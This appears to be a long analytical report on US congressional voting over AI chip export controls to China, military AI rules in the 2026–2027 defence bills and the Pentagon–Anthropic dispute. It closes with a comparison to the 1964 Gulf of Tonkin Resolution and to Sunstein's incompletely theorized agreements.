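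To prevent a repeat of the H20, Mast's bill would also set a lower limit on computing power for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so Nvidia could not design a new product to fall just below the limit for Blackwell. The bill would end all existing licences for covered chips, and the Commerce Department could not issue new ones until the administration had given Congress a plan for keeping the American lead in AI. But the bill would make it easier for American cloud companies to install chips in friendly countries.

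#### What happened in committee

Meeks would have preferred a stronger bill. He had introduced one in December to ban H200 sales outright, but the committee had not taken it up. Roll Call reported that he praised Mast for finding a compromise and accepted a bill that would delay the sales without banning them.

Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, then proposed adding a declaration that selling H200s to China endangers national security. The declaration would have criticized Trump's decision to allow the sales but had no legal force, and the committee rejected it along party lines. The committee voted 42 to 2 for the bill itself, which would limit Trump's power to make similar decisions.

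The two Republicans who voted no, Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia, did not explain why. They are unlikely to oppose chip controls in general, because both had voted for the Remote Access Security Act nine days earlier. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who voted present, had also voted for that act, but he objected to the design of this bill. He thought Congress was "not a good regulator" and wanted its review to come at the start of the licensing process, so that it would not delay production.

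The committee also voted 47 to 0 that day for a yearly report on China's AI capabilities, though requests for reports are among the easiest measures for members of Congress to support.

### How the bills got into the 2026 defence bill

As of January, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had taken no position on AI OVERWATCH, and Axios noted that his support would be important in getting it a floor vote. The measure could also become law as part of the yearly defence bill. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that senators planned to include AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act in their version of that bill. The Chinese embassy objected that "arbitrary disruption" of supply chains served no one's interest.

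Senate Democrats blocked the defence bill in the same week because of the war in Iran, according to Lee, and the House passed its version by only four votes. Democrats who favoured chip controls were therefore holding up the bill most likely to include them.

At a September news conference, Charles Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and two colleagues also pressed Trump over his dealings with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

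#### The Nvidia scandal

In the autumn, prosecutors were examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, had helped to smuggle Nvidia products into China. The company has denied wrongdoing.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Senators from both parties asked whether he had knowingly helped get chips into China. He denied sharing sensitive information and said Nvidia had followed the export rules. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

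Huang also conceded that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of this. The Chip Security Act rests on the claim that smuggling is a real problem, so his testimony made the bill harder to oppose.

Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who leads the AI OVERWATCH effort in the Senate, called the hearing "the most bipartisan hearing I've ever been a part of". He told a defence conference that it had shown why Congress should pass the bills now, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Banks was promoting his own bill, but the Business Times reported that criticism of Huang from both parties had pushed lawmakers to support the package.

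Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had to agree before the bills could go into the defence bill, because his committee handles export controls. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that he had publicly supported them for the first time. The Business Times places his approval before the hearing began, so the hearing can't be the whole explanation.

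By then the wider scandal had been in the news for weeks, so it may well have influenced Scott even though Huang's testimony did not. But senators had been planning since July to use the defence bill. The scandal probably made the bills move faster and made it harder for Nvidia to lobby against them, but most of their support predated it.

In the Toshiba affair of 1987, by contrast, the Senate voted for severe sanctions soon after the scandal broke, and American companies then persuaded Congress to narrow them. Nvidia had months to lobby against the three chip bills before its own scandal broke, so Congress seems less likely to retreat in the same way. Companies could still press for generous exceptions when the Commerce Department writes the detailed rules.

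#### What the final text bans

All three bills are in the compromise text released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, give the main effects:

- Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.
- Congress would gain power over exports of advanced chips.
- Companies would have to do more to track their chips and prevent smuggling.
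- The Commerce Department would have to require a licence for remote access to AI chips.
- The United States would ban the use of American technology in several kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment that companies can currently export to China.

The last item comes from the MATCH Act, which negotiators softened. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden and favours strict controls, still thinks it would have a substantial effect. Much of the equipment comes from companies in allied countries, such as the Dutch firm ASML. The Battle Act of 1951 pressured allies by threatening their American aid. The MATCH Act would use their dependence on American technology, which probably gives the United States more leverage than aid would now that the allies are rich.

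The Blackwell ban was cut from two years in the committee's version to 18 months as the bill moved through Congress, though the Business Times reported the shorter ban as "at least" 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026 and the ban began then, a ban of exactly 18 months would end around June 2028, leaving him about seven months in office to allow the sales. A two-year ban would have lasted until a few weeks before the end of his term.

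When the compromise text appeared, neither chamber had voted on it and Trump had not signed it. The House expected to vote within days.

The defence bill gives the chip measures some protection from a veto, because Trump would have to reject the whole military policy bill to stop them. He did veto an earlier defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, but Congress overrode him. It was the only veto Congress overrode in his first term.

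### Congress against the president

Much of this bipartisanship is in opposition to the president. The White House lobbied against GAIN, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, publicly attacked AI OVERWATCH. But the Remote Access Security Act and the Chip Security Act would close gaps in the controls without reversing any specific decision by Trump.

Even AI OVERWATCH breaks only partly with Trump. He had kept Blackwell out of the deal he announced in December 2025, so a ban on Blackwell would turn his own policy into law. Mast made this argument to Sacks, telling him that he wanted to continue the president's momentum, and said the administration had given technical help with the text. The conflict with Trump was sharper over the H200, but for that chip the committee chose a procedure that would leave the final decision with the president unless two-thirds of each chamber objected.

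Republicans led most of the effort in Congress to limit a Republican president on AI chip exports, which is unusual. Mast's bill had fifteen other Republicans as co-sponsors in January 2026. In 1951, when Truman, a Democrat, was president, Republicans tried to take away his discretion over allied trade, and Democrats voted almost unanimously against the attempt.

These Republicans faced some political backlash for backing the bill. Shortly before the committee vote, around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on it within two days. Some called it a Democratic plot, and two posts contained the same typo. Khawam writes that the publication Model Republic linked several of the accounts to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns, but did not establish who had paid for this one. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

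The campaign seems to have backfired in the committee. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, complained at the meeting about "lies and half-truths", and Bill Huizenga said people were being paid to hold these opinions.

### Should the United States sell China these chips?

Sacks mainly argues that sales keep Chinese AI dependent on American chips. On this view, controls have already helped Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, gain market share. Jensen Huang made the same case in commercial terms in May 2025, when he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years. Lost sales also mean less money for research.

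Sacks also objects that the bill would limit presidential authority. He endorsed a post that said it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. A president who can offer or withhold chips can use them to bargain, and a statutory ban would remove that leverage. The argument is reasonable for trade talks, but it works only if the president is willing to sell, which is what the bill's supporters worry about.

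Nvidia has also opposed building controls into its chips. It argues that hackers could exploit a hidden means of tracking or disabling a chip. Chinese regulators raised a similar concern in July 2025, when they questioned the company about supposed security risks in the H20. Tracking could cost Nvidia sales that are still legal if it makes Chinese buyers distrust American chips.

Supporters of the bills reply that a shortage of computing power is what holds China back, and they can cite Chinese experts. At a summit in January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist gave China at most a 20 per cent chance of having the world's top AI company within five years and named the lack of computing power as the main constraint. Several hundred thousand H200s would ease that shortage considerably. Khawam writes that the number allowed under the January rule would be enough to train models at least as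 good as the best American ones of the time.

They also doubt that the rule could keep the chips away from the Chinese military. The Defense Department lists Tencent, one of the most likely buyers, as a Chinese military company. McGuire thinks no policy can allow sales on this scale and still protect national security. He would therefore ban all AI chip exports to China, which goes further than any bill Congress has advanced.

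Companies on both sides of the debate have a financial interest in the outcome. Chipmakers want to sell to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He may well believe this, but Anthropic would also gain from a ban.

China's behaviour is the best available test of Sacks's argument, and it counts against him. After Trump allowed H20 sales to China again, the Chinese government told companies not to buy the chip. It also asked technology companies to pause H200 orders, and later approved some purchases while reportedly requiring the companies to buy Chinese chips as well. McGuire regards the delays as a negotiating tactic, and he may be right. But if China is making companies buy domestic chips alongside American ones,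 it is protecting its own chipmakers even when Nvidia is free to compete.

Wei Shaojun, the vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". If China intends to build its own industry whatever the United States does, selling it chips is unlikely to create lasting dependence. A ban is unlikely to stop that effort either, but it would leave China with less computing power in the meantime. That is a strong argument for the bills if the next few years matter as much as their supporters think.

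## How have the parties voted on military AI?

Chip controls limit what China's armed forces can buy, but Congress also has to decide how the American armed forces use AI. That raises three separate questions: whether to fund and adopt military AI, who must control weapons that use it, and what the Pentagon may demand of the companies that make it. Democrats and Republicans hardly disagree about adoption, and they have agreed on some rules for weapons, mostly without recorded votes. But a House committee split along party lines when it voted on the government's power over AI companies.

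### Funding and adopting military AI

The defence law for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many meant to speed its adoption, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). One created a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computer systems where staff with little technical knowledge can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Another told senior Pentagon officials to form a committee on advanced AI and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The committee must consider artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work.

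The provisions that restrain the Pentagon are fairly loose. The department must develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, but Congress set no performance thresholds and gave it until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a very powerful model with few users could go unassessed. The committee on advanced AI has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. Members of Congress can support rules like these without agreeing on how cautious the military should be.

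One provision, though, is in tension with the Pentagon leadership's emphasis on speed. Officials must weigh slower development against the benefit of reducing risks such as tampering by adversaries before they impose security standards on AI contractors. A few weeks after the law passed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in an AI strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues expect Congress will have to press the department to take the comparison seriously.

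AI caused little disagreement when the House Armed Services Committee wrote its fiscal 2027 defence bill in June 2026. The committee's *FY27 NDAA Committee Markup Amendment Tracker* shows that members approved the cyber and innovation subcommittee's text and a package of changes to it by voice vote. According to MeriTalk, the text would create a programme for reporting AI failures and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon and a faster way to approve and install new AI models.

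Most amendments at the 14-hour meeting passed or failed along party lines. The committee voted 29 to 27 to rename the Defense Department the Department of War, and a proposal to bar money for military action against Iran failed 26 to 30. The tracker lists each amendment's sponsor and tally but not its subject, so a close vote could have been about AI. But the main fights reported in Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) were over Iran, spending, repair rights, officer promotions and bases with Confederate names.

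Despite agreement on adoption, the committee's bill would cut nearly $137 million from research on the Air Force's drone "wingmen", which would fly alongside piloted jets. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) still called innovation "generally a bright spot" in a year of quarrels between Congress and the Pentagon.

### Who must control the weapons?

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

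Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy an autonomous weapon, which can then operate without someone approving every shot. Senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before the military uses it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

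A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. For three years Congress responded mainly by demanding information:

- The fiscal 2024 law required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive.
- The fiscal 2025 law required yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys.
- The fiscal 2026 law required written notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons for it.

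All three requirements became law inside a defence bill, so the final votes are poor evidence of where the parties stood on them.

The fiscal 2025 law also dealt with nuclear weapons. In 2023 three Democrats and one Republican had proposed banning AI from launching them. The law instead set a milder US policy that AI should not undermine the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still help detect an attack or suggest a response, as long as a person took the final steps.

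The House passed that year's defence bill by 281 to 140 in December 2024. Republicans voted 200 to 16 in favour and Democrats 124 to 81 against. The vote was partisan by the 50 per cent test, but Democrats objected mainly to a ban on some transgender care for service members' children, which had nothing to do with AI. The Senate passed the bill by 85 to 14.

#### The Senate's rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee moved from requesting information to writing rules. Its version of the fiscal 2027 bill would turn the directive's review process into law and define what human judgment requires. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main conditions: people must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and shut it down, and the weapon must have fail-safe controls and keep records of how it selected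 its targets. The bill would also prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Most of this came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware. The committee's Republican majority put the proposal into the draft that members debated, so members didn't vote on it separately and there is no party split to report. Its inclusion is still better evidence of Republican support than a voice vote would be, because the majority could have left it out.

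The Republicans did not accept everything Democrats wanted. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well as from launch decisions, and the committee's text has no such ban. It is also less specific about surveillance inside the United States than several other Democratic bills. The committee also supported autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and proposing a new command for robotic and autonomous systems.

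Testing may be a weak point. The bill would make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions and against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

#### The House's version

The House committee's text is less detailed about weapons but covers more kinds of software. It would extend the policy to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including systems for planning operations and developing targets. If an AI system recommends twenty buildings as targets and a pilot then attacks them with ordinary bombs, the current directive barely addresses the recommendation, because no autonomous weapon has chosen a target.

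In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said this would be a "big change". He said the department had used many such systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He added that human planners with different expertise tend to check one another, while it is almost impossible to see how an AI system reached its answer.

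The House text gives the Pentagon a year to write the new policy. On 5 June, the day after the committee approved its bill, Trump ordered Hegseth in a memorandum to update the directive within 90 days. The committee and the president both wanted a new policy, but the committee also tried to settle some of its contents by requiring the Pentagon to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

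Democrats have shown more interest than Republicans in binding rules. Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly all introduced Senate bills on military AI or autonomous weapons within a few weeks of each other. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, filed an amendment to the House defence bill to address the risks of weapons that engage targets without meaningful human control (House Rules Committee, 2026). Republicans in both chambers have mostly joined such efforts while the defence bill is being written, when they can soften the text.

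### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who may limit the military's use of a private company's AI. In his January memo, Hegseth called for AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic, which was already supplying its Claude models to the Pentagon, wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide among the lawful uses of a product it had bought.

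The exception for weapons went further than existing policy. Directive 3000.09 allows the military to develop and use autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a contract for any lawful use could have covered them.

Talks broke down in February 2026. After Anthropic refused to relax its limits, Trump ordered all federal agencies to remove the company's products from government systems within six months, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. Anthropic challenged the government's measures in court.

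Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, then proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The amendment would have protected companies in Anthropic's position by barring agencies from blacklisting them for refusing to deploy high-risk technology. Democrats argued that Anthropic had asked for reasonable safeguards. One member objected to trying to "figure that out and jam it into this amendment". The committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16, along party lines.

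Yet in June, Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted limits on the same two subjects. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) ties the committee's proposals to the dispute. The bill would ban using AI or autonomous technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, or to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment.

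The two Republican positions are compatible. Someone can believe that Congress should limit the Pentagon's use of AI and still think that a supplier should not set those limits. Liccardo's amendment would have strengthened Anthropic's position, while the Senate text would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. Trump's personal involvement probably mattered too. Voting for the amendment would have meant opposing an order he had just given, while supporting the Senate rules did not require taking Anthropic's side.

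The comparison is limited because it is between a recorded vote in one chamber and a negotiated draft in the other. The Senate text would not have given Anthropic everything it wanted either, because "appropriate" human judgment can include releasing a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

In October, senators from both parties proposed another oversight measure, a bill that would direct the defence secretary to create new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). By early December, Congress had enacted neither this bill nor the Senate committee's limits, and had given companies no new protection against blacklisting.

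### Why did the House split over the 2027 defence bill?

The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June. All 12 votes against came from Democrats, but Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, voted for it. A summary by the committee's Democrats called the bill a continuation of the committee's "strong bipartisan work".

Republican leaders then tied the bill to the SAVE America Act, which would require people to prove their citizenship when they register to vote. They planned to combine the two after the House passed the defence bill and before it went to the Senate. In late June, 14 Republicans joined Democrats to vote down the terms for debating the bill, 198 to 224, according to Breaking Defense's *House GOP defectors tank procedural vote to bring NDAA to floor* (2026).

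In July, Speaker Mike Johnson agreed to merge the two bills to end a revolt by hard-right Republicans, NOTUS's *House OKs a $1 Trillion Defense Bill in a Tight Vote* reported. Democrats on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, tried to remove the merger. They lost 4 to 8 on party lines in the committee's *Vote No. 404*.

The House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 216 to 212. Seven Republicans voted no, according to Legis1's breakdown of the official roll call. The figure of 14 Republican defectors reported in news coverage is from the procedural vote in June.

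Democrats knew that passing the bill before them would also send the election bill to the Senate. The text members voted on did not contain the election bill, but the House Clerk was to add it while preparing the official copy.

#### How much did AI matter?

Disagreement over AI explains almost none of the split. The best evidence comes from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who voted against the bill in committee. *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists AI provisions she had won, including the rules on responsible commanders, the reporting of AI incidents and training for operators on when to override AI. She said she was proud of these provisions, but she voted no because of the bill's cost and because it did not restrain Trump's use of the military, including in Iran and in American cities.

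One member can't speak for all 205, but Democrats had similar reasons in July. NOTUS reported that they largely opposed the bill over the Iran war, the price and its language on transgender people. The bill would authorize about $1.15 trillion, which is $252 billion more than the year before, according to Deseret News' *House Republicans pass NDAA* (2026).

#### The war and the election bill

The effect of the war is harder to separate from that of the election bill. The committee had 30 Republicans, so at least 14 of the 44 votes for the bill in June came from Democrats. In July only six Democrats in the whole House voted for it. At least eight committee Democrats must therefore have withdrawn their support within seven weeks.

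The Iran war was already a major issue in June, when the committee rejected the proposal to cut off money for it. The election bill became part of the plan only after the committee had finished, so the timing suggests that adding it cost the defence bill some Democratic votes. Deseret News also reported that the election bill had further eroded Democratic support. But Smith, who changed sides, gave the war as his reason, and party pressure is stronger on the floor than in committee.

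Earlier bills are a useful check on both explanations.

| House vote on the defence bill | Result | Republicans | Democrats | Share of Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025, final version, December 2024 | 281–140 | 200–16 | 81–124 | 40% |
| Fiscal 2026, first version, September 2025 | 231–196 | 214–4 | 17–192 | 8% |
| Fiscal 2026, final version, December 2025 | 312–112 | 197–18 | 115–94 | 55% |
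| Fiscal 2027, first version, July 2026 | 216–212 | 209–7 | 6–205 | 3% |

The July 2026 total includes one independent, who voted yes. The September 2025 totals come from Fox News, and the Republican figures were calculated by subtraction.

The first version of the fiscal 2026 bill had almost as little Democratic support as the following year's bill, although the House voted on it before the 2026 war and without an election bill attached. Fox News reported that Democrats had spent hours attacking Republican amendments, mainly on transgender issues. Three months later, most Democrats voted for a negotiated compromise version of the bill.

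The war and the election bill probably made a heavily partisan vote slightly more partisan. Compared with the previous year's first version, they can explain a fall of only about five percentage points in Democratic support. The war might still have been enough to lose most Democratic votes, even if the bill had contained nothing else Democrats disliked.

AI is also an unlikely cause, judging by the two fiscal 2026 votes. Most House Democrats voted for the final law even though it included nearly two dozen AI provisions.

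### The December text

The compromise text of 8 December keeps military AI in the defence bill, alongside the new export controls. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the opening titles cover buying weapons and research, and deal mainly with getting autonomous technology into use. They include standards for autonomous systems that destroy small drones, requirements for uncrewed ships to operate on their own, and a plan for reconnaissance units built around drones. Another section sets up a trial of automated tools to protect the data in AI systems.

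Judging by their headings, none of these sections sets rules for when AI may use force. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate's rules on human control, since defence bills usually put such rules in later titles. In the fiscal 2026 law, for example, the requirement to report waivers for autonomous weapons was in Title X and the rules on assessing AI models were in Title XV.

The final defence bill sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026). None of its nine divisions is named after the SAVE America Act, which suggests that negotiators dropped that election bill. If they did, Democrats will have to decide whether to support a defence bill that no longer includes the election measure but still does not limit the war. Their vote will show how much the war alone reduces their support, although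 some would probably return to supporting any compromise, as they did in December 2025.

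## Can a lopsided vote hide disagreement?

A vote can be almost unanimous even when the legislators want different things. The best-known Cold War case is the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of August 1964, which the House passed by 416 to 0 and the Senate by 88 to 2. It was strongly bipartisan by Jordan Tama's 90 per cent test. Lyndon Johnson then used the resolution as legal authority for the Vietnam War. Less than two years after the vote, the senator who had managed the resolution for him held televised hearings that questioned the war.

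### What did members think they were authorizing?

On 2 August 1964, North Vietnamese boats attacked an American destroyer, the Maddox, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later the ship reported a second attack, which historians now know did not happen. President Johnson ordered air strikes and asked Congress for a resolution. The text approved "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces "and to prevent further aggression". It also said the United States was prepared to use force, "as the President determines", to defend countries covered by its Southeast Asian defence treaty, including South Vietnam. It set no limit on time or troop numbers.

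Gaylord Nelson, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked whether Congress was agreeing in advance that Johnson could land as many divisions as he liked. William Fulbright, the Arkansas Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee and managed the Tonkin Gulf resolution, answered, "I do not know what the limits are." According to the extracts in Vassar College's *The Senate Debates the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, August 6–7, 1964*, he said he would deplore a large landing but could not promise it wouldn't happen.

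Nelson then wrote an amendment saying that the United States would stick to aid, training and advice, and would try to stay out of direct combat. Fulbright agreed that this was Johnson's policy but refused the amendment, because the House had already voted and any change would mean delay. Nelson was reassured by the answer and voted yes.

Other supporters read the text very differently. According to Kenworthy's New York Times report on the vote, *Congress Backs President on Southeast Asia Moves; Khanh Sets State of Siege*, Nelson had noticed that some members welcomed the resolution as permission to attack Communist bases in North Vietnam. George Aiken, a Vermont Republican, had voted for the North Atlantic Treaty while denying that it committed him to arming Europe. He supported this resolution too, but "with misgivings". He felt he had to back the president, right or wrong. Only Wayne Morse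 of Oregon and Ernest Gruening of Alaska, both Democrats, voted no.

The House spent forty minutes on the resolution. Its Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the text by 29 to 0, with two members voting present. The committee's report, *Promoting the Maintenance of International Peace and Security in Southeast Asia* (1964), explains that the resolution was deliberately worded to avoid the argument over where the president's powers end and those of Congress begin.

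The disagreement also followed party lines. The historian Robert David Johnson writes in *The US Congress and the Vietnam War* that in the months before the vote, nearly all Senate Democrats opposed widening the war, while Republicans called for a more aggressive policy. Fulbright kept the support of sceptical Democrats by telling them privately that the president would never use the authority but would benefit politically from having it. President Johnson was running against Barry Goldwater, who accused him of weakness in Southeast Asia.

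### How the disagreement came out

According to *LBJ and the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution*, a UMBC student essay, Nelson wrote to the New York Times in October 1964 that Congress had meant to provide advice and supplies, not to join a land war. Early in 1965 Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign and sent combat troops. More than 150,000 were in South Vietnam by the end of that year.

Senators then attacked Johnson from both sides. Fulbright's hearings in early 1966 gave critics of the war a national audience. In the Armed Services Committee, Democrats who supported the war complained that Johnson was not fighting hard enough to destroy the enemy. Almost none of this disagreement showed in the roll calls. When Morse tried to repeal the resolution in March 1966, his proposal won only five votes, including his own.

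The Senate voted 81 to 10 to repeal the resolution in June 1970, according to HISTORY.com's *Senate votes to repeal Gulf of Tonkin resolution* (2009). The senators who voted for repeal also had opposite purposes. The sponsor, Kansas Republican Bob Dole, argued that Richard Nixon had never relied on the resolution and would lose nothing by its repeal. Opponents of the war wanted Congress to take back some of its power. Fulbright, by then one of the war's most prominent critics, voted against repeal because he resented Dole for taking over the idea, according to a summary of CBS News coverage in Ultimate70s' *Wednesday June 24, 1970* (1970). Nixon signed the repeal in January 1971, and the war continued.

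Fulbright later wrote that Congress had authorized a war without knowing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1964 Gulf of Tonkin Resolution* disputes this, noting that senators repeatedly discussed whether the president could use force as he saw fit and agreed that he could. When John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, asked Fulbright whether the resolution would authorize force that could lead to war, Fulbright said that was how he read it.

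The debate supports the Council's reading of what senators knew about the text. But many of them clearly did not expect Johnson to use the authority, and their votes depended on that expectation.

Some of the later opposition was new. The Senate Historical Office's *Chairman J. William Fulbright and the 1964 Tonkin Gulf Resolution* (2023) recounts that officials did not tell Congress about the Maddox commander's doubts that the second attack had happened. Senators who turned against the war after learning this, or after seeing the war go badly, had changed their minds. But Nelson and Aiken had stated their doubts before any of that happened.

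### Why do votes overstate agreement?

The simplest reason a lopsided vote can hide disagreement is vague wording. Supporters of the Tonkin resolution could each imagine the policy they preferred, because the text left the choice to the president. In 1972 the Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 to 2, the same margin as its Tonkin vote. The treaty set numerical limits on what each side could build, so senators had less room to imagine different policies, but they still argued in the 1980s over whether it covered weapons in space.

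Leaders also choose what comes to a vote and when. Johnson's officials had drafted the Tonkin text months before the attacks. In May 1964, when the CIA director predicted that a resolution would pass easily, Johnson's national security adviser replied, "Convert Morse first." The administration waited, and a reported attack on American ships made opposition much harder. In spring 1965 Johnson considered asking for a second resolution. That vote might have shown the split among Senate Democrats, but he dropped the idea because it might start an argument among them.

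In May 1965, President Johnson asked Congress for $700 million for military operations in Vietnam and treated the request as a vote on his policy. The House approved it 408 to 7, and only three senators voted no. A member who opposed the escalation had to choose between supporting it and refusing money to troops already in the field. Members face the same problem when they vote on the yearly defence bill.

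Members can also support a measure without having to live with the results if they expect the president to veto it or negotiators to remove it. Fulbright's private assurances had a similar effect in 1964, because they led senators to think Johnson would not use the power they were granting him.

Finally, members may fear looking weak or disloyal. According to DocsTeach, even politicians who worried about American involvement in Vietnam backed the resolution because they did not want to seem "soft on communism" before the November elections. Frances Bolton, an Ohio Republican quoted in The VVA Veteran, told the House that this was a time for members "of whatever political persuasion" to unite behind the commander in chief. Members who think this way may vote for almost anything the president proposes in a crisis, so their votes are weak evidence of what they think of the policy.

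### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more favourable view of people who vote together for different reasons. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), he calls the result an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that people agree on what to do without agreeing on the deeper principles behind it. For example, one person may want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, another because the species keep ecosystems stable, and a third because one of them might yield a new medicine. All three can support the same law.

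His most detailed example is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for federal judges. Some people wanted it to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the seven members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences based on deterrence, but nobody had evidence on how small differences in punishment affected crime. The commission gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences judges had imposed.

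Sunstein argues that this approach lets people with limited time reach decisions despite deep disagreement and spares them from attacking each other's basic beliefs. It also makes defeat easier to accept. Those on the losing side "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has formally rejected their principles. He does not claim that the decisions will be good, since people can agree on a bad rule. He was writing mainly about judges and thought legislators had more reason to argue openly about principles.

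Agreement can also be incomplete in the opposite way, when people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as supporters of racial equality did over affirmative action. Sunstein observes that legislators often create regulatory agencies this way, agreeing that rules should be "reasonable" and leaving someone else to decide what that means. The Tonkin resolution was a similar agreement. Nearly everyone accepted that the United States should resist aggression, and Johnson decided what that involved.

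This vagueness is sometimes useful. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" is crucial to writing constitutions. But courts and later generations can work out what a constitution's phrases mean, whereas the Tonkin resolution left its meaning to the president, who could act before anyone objected.

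#### The case for using it in AI policy

*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, applies Sunstein's idea to AI. Some people who wanted to make AI safer worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about the possible dangers of much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas feared that this split would lead policymakers to treat the field as a set of rival interest groups, and that the field would miss its chance to shape early rules.

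In "Bridging the Gap", Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argue that an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons, makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. One of their examples is military AI, where activists and lawyers with different concerns had already worked together for years. Another is disinformation, where someone worried about the next election and someone worried about society's ability to handle a future crisis could both support measures against AI-generated falsehoods.

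Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this sort can be brittle. Because nobody has worked out its limits, it may suddenly collapse over a new question. It can also end discussion too early, when further talks might have led both sides to prefer a different policy. And if the agreement covers only a vague phrase such as "responsible AI", it may produce no action while making it harder to discuss the disagreement openly. As a remedy, they propose agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

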